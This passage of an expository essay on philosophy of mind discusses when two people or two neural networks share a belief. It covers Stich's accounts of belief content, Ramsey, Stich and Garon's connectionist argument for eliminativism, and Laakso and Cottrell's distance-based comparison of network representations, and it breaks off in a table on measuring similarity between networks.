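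We can stop the spread by considering what a belief would cause in combination with other beliefs, whether or not the person has them. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, calls this a narrow causal account. Stich believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates was a man, and has inferred that Socrates was mortal. Otto also believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. On the narrow causal account, they can share the belief about men if Otto would make the same inference on learning that Socrates was a man. Ben would infer that whales eat animals if he learned that krill are animals, so he and Ann can share their first two beliefs after all.

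But people also differ in how they reason. Stich cites an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, who showed people four half-covered cards and asked which covers they would have to remove to check the claim that if there is a circle on the left of a card, there is a circle on the right. A few people gave the right answer, but many more chose a wrong pair of covers. We would naturally say that they all understood the task and had the same beliefs about it, but on a strict narrow causal account their beliefs differed, because they drew different conclusions from them. On that account, a blind person and a sighted person also could not share the belief that there is a cat in the next room, even if the same friend had just told them both, because only the sighted person could have acquired it by looking.

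### Mrs T and President McKinley

A narrow causal account can also attribute beliefs too readily. Stich gives the slightly idealised example of Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman, she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In old age she gradually lost her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died.

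Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. On the narrow causal account she still did, because if the disease had erased her other memories but left this one and her ability to reason intact, this belief would have had its old effects once the others were restored. Stich's survey was informal, and he admits that people's judgements about such cases change easily with how the question is worded. Still, the account doesn't explain why so many people thought her memory loss mattered.

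Another response to holism is to treat only some connections as essential to a belief. Perhaps nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without knowing that assassinated people are dead, but one can believe it without knowing how long a president's term lasts. This would explain the judgement about Mrs T, and it would allow Ann and Ben to share a belief about what whales eat, provided that knowing what krill are is not essential. But it is hard to find a principle for choosing the essential connections. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we can't draw a sharp line between what a word means and what people believe about the things it refers to. It is also hard to draw a line in Mrs T's decline. She forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, then what a president does, and eventually what death is, and it would be arbitrary to say that her belief about McKinley ended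 at any particular moment.

A belief's content might instead depend on its relations to the world. Stich describes Tom, a modern American, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman. Each knows a few facts about someone called "Ike", including that he was a politician who played a lot of golf. Tom's Ike is Dwight Eisenhower, while Dick's is the fictional Reginald Angell-James. Although Tom's and Dick's inner sentences could match in every causal respect, most people Stich asked were inclined to say that the two men have different beliefs, because the beliefs are about different people.

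The same reasoning led Putnam to imagine Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. Block notes that, if Putnam is right, your counterpart there could have exactly your functional organisation and still not believe that water is wet. Having the same organisation would then not be enough to have the same beliefs.

On this approach, Ann and Ben can share a belief about krill, however badly Ben misunderstands them, because both are thinking about the same creatures. But the approach doesn't explain the judgement about Mrs T. Her use of McKinley's name still went back to McKinley, and if that kind of history alone fixed her beliefs, her memory loss would not have changed them.

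It also leaves out some of what we need to explain behaviour. In a case Stich takes from the philosopher John Perry, a bear attacks a man, and both the man and an onlooker believe that the bear is attacking him. The man rolls into a ball, and the onlooker runs for help. Their beliefs are about the same man and the same bear, but they act differently because only the man would say, "I am being attacked."

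### Similar enough for the purpose

Stich concludes in *A Content Theory of Belief*, the next chapter of the same book, that sharing a belief is a matter of similarity, not an exact relation. When we say that someone believes that McKinley was assassinated, we mean roughly that the person is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "McKinley was assassinated." The states may be similar in what they tend to cause, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they are about. Which of these matters most, and how close the match has to be, depends on the context, just as the Soviet Union counted as more similar to Canada when the subject was climate and to Cuba when it was politics.

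Stich tests the idea by imagining Mrs T in an experiment where she sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenters tell her that the red button will stop the shocks if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to the red button, and it is hard to resist saying that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated. She remembers no more than before, but we are now interested in an inference she can still make rather than in what she understands about death.

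We can treat Ann and Ben the same way. In a quiz about what whales eat, we would say that they both believe the answer is krill. If we are about to send one of them to collect krill, the difference between their beliefs matters, because Ben will look for a plant.

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, object to defining a person's belief by what the speaker attributing it would say. They describe a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. The child thinks, correctly, that his father has beliefs about it that he himself could not express. The definition makes this thought contradictory, because it requires the father to be in a state that would normally lead the child to express the belief. They argue more generally that what one person can believe doesn't depend on what another person can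 say.

Stich partly answers this objection. When he discusses future scientists whose theories we don't understand, he suggests that we imagine what we would say if we had learned those theories, and the child could perhaps do something similar. The objection also applies only to using the speaker as the standard of comparison. Similarity could still be the right relation, since Ann's belief could resemble Ben's even if nobody else could put either into words.

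Stich's account also doesn't imply that we can attribute beliefs however we like. Fodor and Lepore point out that even when a definition mentions a speaker, there can be a plain fact about whether John is in the kind of state that would normally make Smith say it is raining. Similarly, once we specify in what respect and to what degree two people must be similar, there can be a fact about whether they are similar enough.

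Stich was more pessimistic about using belief in science. According to Marras's review of his book, Stich thought our ways of classifying beliefs were too vague, and too dependent on context and observer, for science. Scientists could try to replace these everyday judgements with a measure of similarity. But to measure how far Ann's surrounding beliefs overlap with Ben's, they must first decide which of her beliefs are the same as his, which is the problem they started with. To avoid this, they would need to compare the two systems without first matching their beliefs, perhaps by comparing the distances between patterns of activation.

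## What do two small networks that store the same facts have in common?

Nobody can list everything that Ann and Ben believe, so it is hard to pick out two people with the same beliefs and then look for what else they share. Small networks are easier to compare, because experimenters choose the facts they learn. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained two networks to judge simple statements about animals. Both networks stored the fact that dogs have fur, but the three philosophers argued that neither contained anything we could call the belief that dogs have fur, and that the two had no relevant feature in common. ("Connectionism" is the approach that models the mind with neural networks.)

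### Seventeen statements about animals

The first network, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each statement goes in as a row of sixteen 0s and 1s. The first eight stand for the animal and the last eight for what it has:

| Animal | Code | What it has | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 11000011 | fur | 00001111 |
| Cats | 11001100 | paws | 00110011 |
| Fish | 11110000 | fleas | 00111111 |
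| | | legs | 00111100 |
| | | scales | 00110000 |
| | | fins | 00001100 |
| | | gills | 00000011 |
| | | eggs | 11001000 |

"Dogs have fur" is therefore 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

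Network A then correctly classified two new statements, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. Its training set had included statements that dogs have legs and that both cats and dogs have fur, paws and fleas, so the network had some basis for treating the two animals alike.

Network B has the same design. Ramsey and colleagues trained it the same way on the same sixteen statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two trained networks differed in many places, and comparing them did not reveal any part of Network B that stored the extra fact.

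### What common sense expects of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues think this way of storing facts conflicts with an assumption of folk psychology, which they call propositional modularity. The assumption is that beliefs are separate inner states, each with its own content and each able to act as a cause on its own.

The way we talk about forgetting shows that common sense treats beliefs as separate from one another. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He had to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief, but once he has that background, he can apparently gain or lose the belief by itself. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this is slightly too strong. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring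 him. So beliefs come and go in small clusters, but Egan accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity.

The claim about causes matters more to the argument. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We may never find out which, but we assume that the question has an answer, as we did about the prospector who had two reasons to go west.

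Older computer models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, which is a diagram of labelled points and links rather than a neural network, every stored proposition has its own point. A programmer can delete the point for "Cats have paws" without changing the others, and can check whether a particular search reached that point.

### Two separate conclusions

Network A has nothing like these points. When it receives "Dogs have fur", eight of its input units are on. Six of them are also on for "Cats have fur", and the other two are on for every statement about dogs. All four hidden units contribute to every answer. We can't find one set of weights that holds the fact that cats have fur and another that holds the fact that dogs have fur, so we can't say whether the first fact helped the network answer the question about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no state or part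 of the network is the belief that dogs have fur.

They also draw a conclusion about what different networks share. We ordinarily treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can generalise about. For instance, if we tell them that a borzoi is a dog, they will usually expect it to have fur. Philosophers call a description "projectable" if it supports such generalisations. Unlike "bought on a Tuesday", "made of copper" is projectable, because we can test some copper wires to learn how others will conduct electricity.

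We could train any number of other networks on the seventeen statements, with a few added or removed. Ramsey and colleagues expect that each would store the fact that dogs have fur, and would differ from Networks A and B as much as those two differ from each other. They conclude that these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe, meaning no feature that would let us generalize from some of the networks to the others.

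The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. An exact copy of Network A would store its facts just as inseparably, but it would share every feature with the original. Two machines could also each keep a fact in a separate part and have no physical feature in common, like the Coke machines, one of which recorded five cents with a lever and the other with an electric charge. We can establish the first conclusion by examining how a single network stores its facts, but we have to compare networks to establish the second.

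### If human memory works like this

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like these networks, then eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, is true. They offer no argument that memory does work this way and say it is too early to tell. An opponent who thinks people obviously have beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that human memory must work differently. Ramsey and colleagues expect critics of connectionism, such as Fodor, to welcome their argument for that reason.

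The conditional covers only networks that spread their information over many weights and whose hidden units don't individually stand for anything recognisable. The network must also be meant as a theory of how people think. If it only describes the hardware on which some other kind of thinking runs, as a wiring diagram describes the hardware under a word processor, it doesn't compete with folk psychology.

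Many early objections targeted the "if" part of the conditional, that networks of this kind are good models of human memory. Dennett and others doubted that such networks could learn thousands of propositions. Other critics pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas a network needs retraining to learn one new fact. Ramsey and colleagues think they have some reply to each objection, but they don't need one, because the conditional can be true even if such networks are bad models of human memory.

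The step from "no part of the network is a belief" to "beliefs do not exist" is weaker. Chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, does not exist. Astronomers who rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets still accepted that planets exist and concluded only that he had been wrong about them. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which precedent to follow is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan would treat beliefs like the planets. He expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a generous view would let phlogiston exist too, since we could say it was oxygen all along.

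Stich soon withdrew this reply. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he argues that no theory of reference settles what a word refers to when the theory behind the word is badly mistaken. If so, eliminativism is probably neither true nor false. His change of mind doesn't affect the two conclusions about networks, because neither depends on what the word "belief" refers to.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

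Perhaps Network A does store its facts separately, in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, which makes it hard to find by reading the memory. Yet a programmer who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics should give some reason to expect one. Interpretability researchers now look for separate features in much larger networks, often with tools built for the purpose.

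The published input codes already give critics something to work with, at least for the extra statement. The ninth and tenth input units are on for "eggs" and off for everything else. The eight weights that lead from them to the hidden units therefore have no effect on the original sixteen statements. We can use this to add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by hand:

1. Copy the weights from the fourteenth input unit to the ninth.
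2. Set the weights from the tenth input unit to zero.

"Eggs" turns on inputs 9, 10 and 13, while "fins" turns on 13 and 14. After the change, every hidden unit receives the same total for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have fins", so the network answers "true" to both. Its answers to the original sixteen statements stay the same.

The edit adds something close to the small clusters that Egan described, rather than a single belief. The edited network treats eggs like fins for every animal, so it also outputs "false" for "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs". A question that Ramsey and colleagues call senseless also has a definite answer here, because whatever those eight weights store about eggs has no effect on Network B's output for "Dogs have fur". The same method doesn't work for "Dogs have fur" itself, because other statements use every one of its inputs. Ramsey and colleagues' first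 conclusion is therefore more secure for the original sixteen facts than for the one they added.

Several critics suggested looking at the activations instead of the weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units have the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages), and perhaps that pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs outlast activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until now. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while it is processing that statement.

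A more careful version identifies the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern. Network A is always disposed to produce that pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues object that these dispositions still can't do what Clouseau's beliefs do. The same weights produce all of the network's dispositions, so we can't say that one was at work on a particular occasion while another was idle.

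Network A is a poor test of this last point, however, because it doesn't draw conclusions from stored facts as Clouseau did. It receives one statement and gives one verdict, so there is no inference in which it could use one fact and not the other. A network that reasoned in steps might briefly activate a pattern for the train and none for the hotel, even if it stored both facts in the same weights. The lasting belief would then be a disposition, which the network would use on a given occasion by activating a pattern. Experiments on networks that can reason are needed to find out whether any network works like that.

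### Does a belief have to be a separate part?

Other philosophers accept that Network A has no separate part for each fact, but deny that this matters. According to Stich, Andy Clark proposed that we can identify which belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. If I see a car crash and dial 999, my belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because without it I would not have dialled. My belief that cats have fur did not cause the call, because I would have dialled anyway. We can ask such questions about a network without finding a separate part for each belief.

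Stich replies with a version of the Clouseau case in which only the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then gives the wrong result, because the train belief caused the inference even though the inference would have happened without it. The test we applied to the prospector fails in the same way if a man who went for the gold would otherwise have gone for his cough. Stich notes that such cases are not unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

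Egan objects more fundamentally that Ramsey and colleagues move too quickly from "no separate part represents this fact" to "the representation of this fact causes nothing". The second claim follows only if a representation must be a separate part to be a cause, and they never argue for that. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can truthfully say that the gene has a distinct effect on the body, even though the chemical structure that makes it up may not count as a single thing in the laws of biochemistry. Similarly, beliefs could be separate causes in the vocabulary of folk psychology even if connectionist theory had no name for the structures that make them up.

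This is a good reason not to infer that beliefs don't exist just because the theory of networks doesn't include them. But geneticists can compare people with and without the sickle cell gene to see what difference it makes. To make the same kind of comparison with Network A, we would need to vary its information about dogs and fur while holding the rest fixed, and the overlap in its weights makes that difficult.

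Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, try to meet this demand with an actual network. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that activating the units and connections that encode one representation must also activate every other representation encoded by the same units and connections. They present their network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though that representation is stored in a distributed way.

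The counterexample works only if the same stored item is both spread out and separable. A network in which some items overlap and others can be removed is not enough. The egg edit to Network A has this weakness. Its eight weights are easy to change separately because none of the sixteen original statements uses them, so the edit provides little evidence about facts whose storage does overlap.

Common sense also may not make the demands that Ramsey and colleagues attribute to it. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, denies that ordinary beliefs are basically discrete. He thinks folk psychology already includes a moderate holism, in which beliefs partly depend on one another but remain distinct to some degree. The common judgement about Mrs T supports him, but it doesn't remove the Clouseau problem, because two beliefs can share a background and still play different parts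 in a particular inference.

Clark later went further in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark adopts most of Dennett's view in the book and denies that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. To avoid counting a robot with a giant lookup table as a believer, Clark adds two conditions. A believer must be able to recognise that it has misapplied a concept, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the first condition, although his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He also complains that philosophers on both sides, himself included, have announced what ordinary people think about belief without doing the research to find out.

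In *Two Contrasts*, his reply to the paper, Dennett (1991) agrees that any particular part of folk psychology could be overthrown, but he expects most of it to last. His subtitle contrasts "folk craft" with "folk science". *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of course notes from the University of Hong Kong, explains the contrast using everyday physics. When water runs across a table towards us, we jump back, unless the table has a raised edge to stop it. This skill is quick and usually reliable, though it misleads us about siphons. If understanding people is mainly a skill of this kind, discovering that brains lack separate belief-states would not show that we had been using a false theory.

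On Dennett's definition, differences in wiring would not prevent Networks A and B from sharing a belief. Neither network probably does enough to count as a believer in his full sense, since they only judge a handful of statements. But the point about wiring would also apply to larger systems with more varied behaviour. His answer therefore avoids eliminativism but leaves open whether the two networks have anything in common inside.

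### What nobody compared

The evidence that networks A and B have nothing in common is weak. They differ in their training data as well as their weights, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra statement about fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues do not compare two networks trained on the same sixteen statements from different starting weights. If such a pair differed as much as A and B do, most of the difference between A and B would not come from the extra statement.

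Some of the difference between the two networks might be only in the order of their hidden units, as in the swapped same-or-different network, which would not be a real difference in organisation. Ramsey and colleagues don't report trying to match the hidden units of one network with those of the other, or looking for a common structure in any other way.

The two networks could have shared at least one structure. The codes for fur, paws and legs each contain four 1s, the code for fleas contains six, and the codes for scales, fins and gills each contain two. A network could therefore judge all sixteen statements correctly by counting the 1s in the second half of the input and checking the third input unit, which shows whether the animal is a fish. A high count means the statement is true if the animal is a dog or cat and false if it is a fish, and a low count means the reverse. The same rule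 gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", the two new statements that Network A judged correctly.

The code for eggs contains three 1s. A network that treated three as high would output "false" for "Fish have eggs", and one that treated three as low would output "true". Two such networks could differ only in this cutoff and both accept "Dogs have fur" for the same reason. That reason would be a projectable feature, because we could use it to predict how other networks with the same rule would treat statements they had never seen. For example, they should all accept a statement that pairs dogs with the meaningless code 00101011, because that code contains four 1s.

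The published results don't show whether Network A or Network B used this rule. If both did, Ramsey and colleagues would be wrong that the networks had no such feature in common. They would still be right that neither network contained a separate belief that dogs have fur, because the rule doesn't distinguish dogs from cats or fur from paws.

We can look for a shared rule without guessing it in advance by comparing how each network groups the statements. If the hidden units responded only to the count and to whether the animal was a fish, "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" would produce the same activations within each network, even if those activations differed between the networks. Ramsey and colleagues considered only whether each activation pattern might be a belief, and did not compare the distances between patterns. Gary Cottrell and Aarre Laakso later made that comparison. Ramsey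 and colleagues had credited Cottrell, among others, with suggesting that beliefs might be activation patterns.

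## Can a shared geometry stand in for a shared encoding?

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared the distances between activation patterns to defend a theory of meaning called state-space semantics. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed in 1989 that a concept is a position in activation space, and that two concepts are similar in meaning when their positions are close together. He illustrated this with a space of faces, in which each dimension stands for a property such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie near one another.

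If the theory is right, two people could share a concept without having the same pattern of brain activity. They would need only spaces of the same shape, with the concept in the same place in each. Laakso and Cottrell say the theory fits some findings in psychology. For example, different people largely agree about which things are similar, and people identify a word faster when a related word comes just before it.

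### When do two spaces have the same dimensions?

Fodor and his co-author Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had only moved the problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
2. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions are the same for both.
3. Each dimension stands for a property, so we have to know when a dimension in one head stands for the same property as a dimension in another.
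4. But that is the question of when two states have the same meaning, which the theory was supposed to answer.

Suppose one dimension in your space of faces is the width of the nose, but the corresponding dimension in mine is the person's weight. A face in your space could then have the same position as a face in mine and look nothing like it. The problem seems worse for neural networks, because if one network has three hidden units and another has ten, their spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

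People's dimensions may also differ because people know different things. Fodor and Lepore (1999) give an example about Nebraska in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Suppose Ann thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara. Ann's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara that Ben's lacks. State-space semantics gives no rule for comparing positions in the two spaces, or for deciding how much the extra dimension matters. Fodor and Lepore think this restates holism's old difficulty about shared beliefs in geometrical terms.

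### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell argue that we don't have to match the dimensions of two spaces, because their points represent the same things if the distances among them are the same. They record each network's hidden activations for the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. The correlation is 1 if one list rises exactly in step with the other, and 0 if the lists show no tendency to rise together.

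Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Network X has two hidden units, Network Y has three, and both receive a green, a yellow and a blue sample:

| Sample | Activations in X | Activations in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 8) |
| Yellow | (3, 0) | (3, 6, 14) |
| Blue | (0, 4) | (8, 4, 0) |

The activations have no obvious resemblance. To find the distance between green and yellow in Y, we take the differences on the three units, which are 3, 6 and 6, square them, add the squares to get 81, and take the square root, which is 9. The full lists are:

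| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Green and yellow | 3 | 9 |
| Green and blue | 4 | 12 |
| Yellow and blue | 5 | 15 |

Every distance in Y is three times the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation is 1. If the distances in Y were instead 15 between green and blue and 12 between yellow and blue, the correlation would be 0.5.

Moving, rotating or reflecting a whole space leaves its distances unchanged, and correlation ignores overall scale. Swapping two hidden units, as in the same-or-different network, therefore doesn't change the score. But doubling one unit's activations does, even if we halve its outgoing weights to keep the outputs the same. Doing this to the first unit of Network X lowers the network's correlation with the original to about 0.37, so a low score doesn't prove that two networks work differently.

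### Networks that sort colours

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different codes for the same samples, and compared the networks to species with different sense organs:

| Code | What the network received | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Twelve readings of light at different wavelengths, each a number from 0 to 1 | 12 |
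| Binary | The same readings, each written as eight 0s and 1s | 96 |
| Gaussian | The same readings, each spread over five units that respond most to different levels | 60 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in the list, one unit for each | 3 |

In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units on each code, starting from different random weights. Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on different codes also matched well. Correlations were above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between those three and the sequential code.

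The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the sequential code and a fuller version of the real code with 61 readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks with the same code was 0.934 for both codes. The hidden layers did not simply copy their inputs, since the distances between hidden patterns correlated with the distances between input patterns at an average of only 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential code.

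These results are good evidence that networks with different numbers of units can arrange the same inputs in nearly the same shape. They also count against Ramsey and colleagues' expectation that networks with different weights would share no feature that supports generalisation. If we had measured the colour networks with three to nine hidden units, we could have predicted fairly well how a network with ten would arrange the samples. But these networks learned to name colours rather than to judge statements, so we still don't know what Networks A and B had in common.

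The evidence about different input codes is weaker. The real and Gaussian codes had almost the same distances before training, with a correlation near 1, and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. The sequential code is the hardest test because its distances were almost unrelated to those of the other codes. In the second experiment, the hidden layers of networks with the real and sequential codes had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is probably because they trained these networks for less time, but they don't report testing that explanation with longer training.

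They published a longer article in 2000. According to Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, that article ranked the distances between pairs of samples from shortest to longest and compared the rankings instead of the sizes of the distances. The networks again matched closely unless they had fewer than three hidden units.

Some of the agreement may come from the five colour names that every network learned to produce. Two networks with four or more hidden units could each put all the samples of a colour at a single point and keep the five points equally far apart. The distances between samples in one network would then have a correlation of 1 with those in the other, but we could conclude only that both had learned to sort the samples into the same five groups.

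Networks trained on the same task don't always develop the same geometry, however. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to many more networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which also matched human judgements of colour. But among fairly simple networks that recognised faces, the arrangement of the facial categories could vary between networks, and it didn't always match which faces people would call similar. The colour networks may have been more consistent because colours have a natural order, with orange between red and yellow, whereas a set of faces may not.

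### Neurons and properties

In 1998, Churchland welcomed the colour experiments as "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". He also revised his theory. In a passage Shea quotes, he says a point's content depends on its position relative to other meaningful points, rather than to the axes of the space, and on its causal relations to stable features of the world.

Fodor and Lepore reply that Laakso and Cottrell's experiments measured a different space from the one that was supposed to explain meaning. Each dimension of the measured space is a unit in a network, and a position on it is that unit's activation. In the space that was supposed to explain meaning, each dimension is a property, such as the width of a nose. The experiments show how two systems can be in similar states even if they have different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore regard this as a case of multiple realisation,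 which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland needs a further argument to get from similar activations to similar contents, and they don't think he has one.

Fodor and Lepore also offer a counterexample. Suppose my space has three dimensions, for hardness, colour from black to white, and weight. Yours has the same three and a fourth for how animate a thing is. We put rocks in the same place on the three dimensions we share, but you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are similar, even though my space fits inside yours.

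This example counts against comparing only the shared dimensions, but Laakso and Cottrell's method uses every dimension of each space. Suppose rocks and turtles are 3 apart on the three shared dimensions and, in your space, also 4 apart in animacy. The distance between them is then 5 in your space but 3 in mine. Unless your other distances grow in the same proportion, the correlation will fall below 1. The method can therefore detect your odd belief about rocks if the inputs include turtles or something else suitable. Fodor and Lepore's distinction between units and properties is the stronger part of their reply because it applies even when the distances match perfectly.

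They also doubt whether similarity of meaning would be much use, even if we could measure it. Imitation diamonds are made to be similar to diamonds, but a person who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation. If we said only that she wants something similar to a diamond, we would wrongly predict that an imitation would satisfy her. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is also a lot like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma.

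Stich let the context decide which similarities matter, but a single correlation combines every difference between the inputs into one number regardless of context. Two networks could therefore have a high correlation and still differ on the one pair of inputs we care about.

Shea replies that a theory based on similarity can also define identical content as the limiting case, a perfect match. Two networks would match perfectly if they had the same design and starting weights and were trained on the same samples in the same order. People never match perfectly, so we explain what they do using contents that are close enough. This shows that similarity of content is a coherent idea, but we would still have to decide how close the contents must be in the case of the woman who wants a diamond.

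### Can spaces with the same shape be about different things?

Suppose a third network sorts bowls of soup into cold, warm and hot. Its patterns for cold and warm are 3 apart, those for warm and hot are 4 apart, and those for cold and hot are 5 apart. If we pair cold with yellow, warm with green and hot with blue, the correlation between its distances and Network X's is 1, but nobody would conclude that Network X's pattern for yellow means "cold".

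Churchland could reply that three points are too few. 627 samples have 196,251 distances between them, and a network that dealt with soup would be very unlikely to match them all by chance. A detailed match is therefore good evidence that two networks deal with the same subject. But this doesn't show that the match makes their states about that subject. A street plan of an imaginary town might happen to fit a real town exactly, but it still wouldn't be a map of the real town.

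Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the input that produced it, so they know from the start which points in the two networks correspond, such as the points for yellow. We can use the distances between points to check whether two networks arrange the same inputs alike, but the link between a point and yellow things comes from outside the space. Churchland's revised theory supplies this link with its clause about causal relations to the world.

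Fodor and Lepore then ask why we need the geometry. If causal relations to red things can make a state mean "red", causal relations to dogs should be able to make another state mean "dog", wherever that state lies in the space. To answer them, a defender of state-space semantics has to show that the distances contribute something to meaning that the causal relations don't.

The same issue arises when scientists use distances to compare brains with neural networks, a technique called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has produced contradictory findings, possibly because researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from the comparisons.

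### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, gives the distances a more modest role. He asks what kind of thing inside a network has content. In his earlier thesis, he points out that networks that do the same task would rarely share any content if, as people often assume, each hidden unit stood for some small property and a pattern of activation stood for a combination of them. Adding one unit would then change the content of every pattern.

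He proposes that clusters carry content. A cluster is a group of points that lie close together in activation space and far from other points. We use the distances to find the clusters, then look at the world to learn what each one represents. A cluster represents the property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, if that property is relevant to the network's task. In NETtalk, for example, vowels and consonants formed separate clusters.

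The main argument for clusters is that they help explain how networks succeed with inputs they have never seen. A new input often produces a new pattern of activation, but the pattern falls into an existing cluster, and the next layer responds similarly to nearby patterns. The network therefore tends to give the right answer if the new input has the property that earlier inputs in that cluster shared, but it has misrepresented the input if that property is missing.

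Shea also describes an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It failed badly on a new batch because it had learned to detect a difference in light. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning, and those without tanks in the afternoon.

Clusters can have the same contents in two networks even if the networks arrange them differently. In the version of Network Y whose correlation with X was 0.5, green had moved so that it was further from blue than yellow was. If each of the three points were the centre of a cluster of similar samples, both networks would still have a cluster for each colour. Shea concludes that networks can share content without matching distances, though he thinks matching distances are enough if the networks learned from the same samples and give the same outputs.

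The sequential code makes even that doubtful. Its networks received no information about light, only a sample's number in a list already arranged by colour. They could classify a new sample correctly only if someone first filed it among others of the same colour. There is a good case that their clusters represented places in the list, just as the tank network's clusters represented light. Yet in the first experiment, these networks' distances fairly closely matched those of the networks that received light readings. If a network of each kind could match perfectly, the two could have the same shape, samples and outputs, yet one would represent colours and the other places in a list.

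Shea's proposal also helps answer an objection that the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised against Churchland in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters, so the distances around "grandmother" will differ greatly between their brains. If the distances determine the concept, they don't share it. On Shea's view, the distances only pick out the clusters, so differences in what surrounds a cluster need not change what it represents.

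But the clusters in Shea's examples do something much simpler than thinking about grandmothers. An active cluster represents that the current sample has a certain property, such as being yellow. It can't represent that some other sample is yellow, or that most lemons are. Shea says his account of these networks doesn't extend to thoughts built from concepts, and the belief that dogs have fur appears to be one of those.

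## How is sameness between two networks measured?

Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances gives the same score however we rotate a network's activation space, but the score falls if we double one unit's activations. Among other tests, the strictest ignores little more than the order of the units, and the most lenient ignores any difference that a simple trained layer can undo.

Suppose a layer with two units receives four pictures. The first unit separates cats from cars, and the second, more weakly, separates black from white. Another network has the same four points rotated by 45 degrees:

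| Picture | Original | Rotated |
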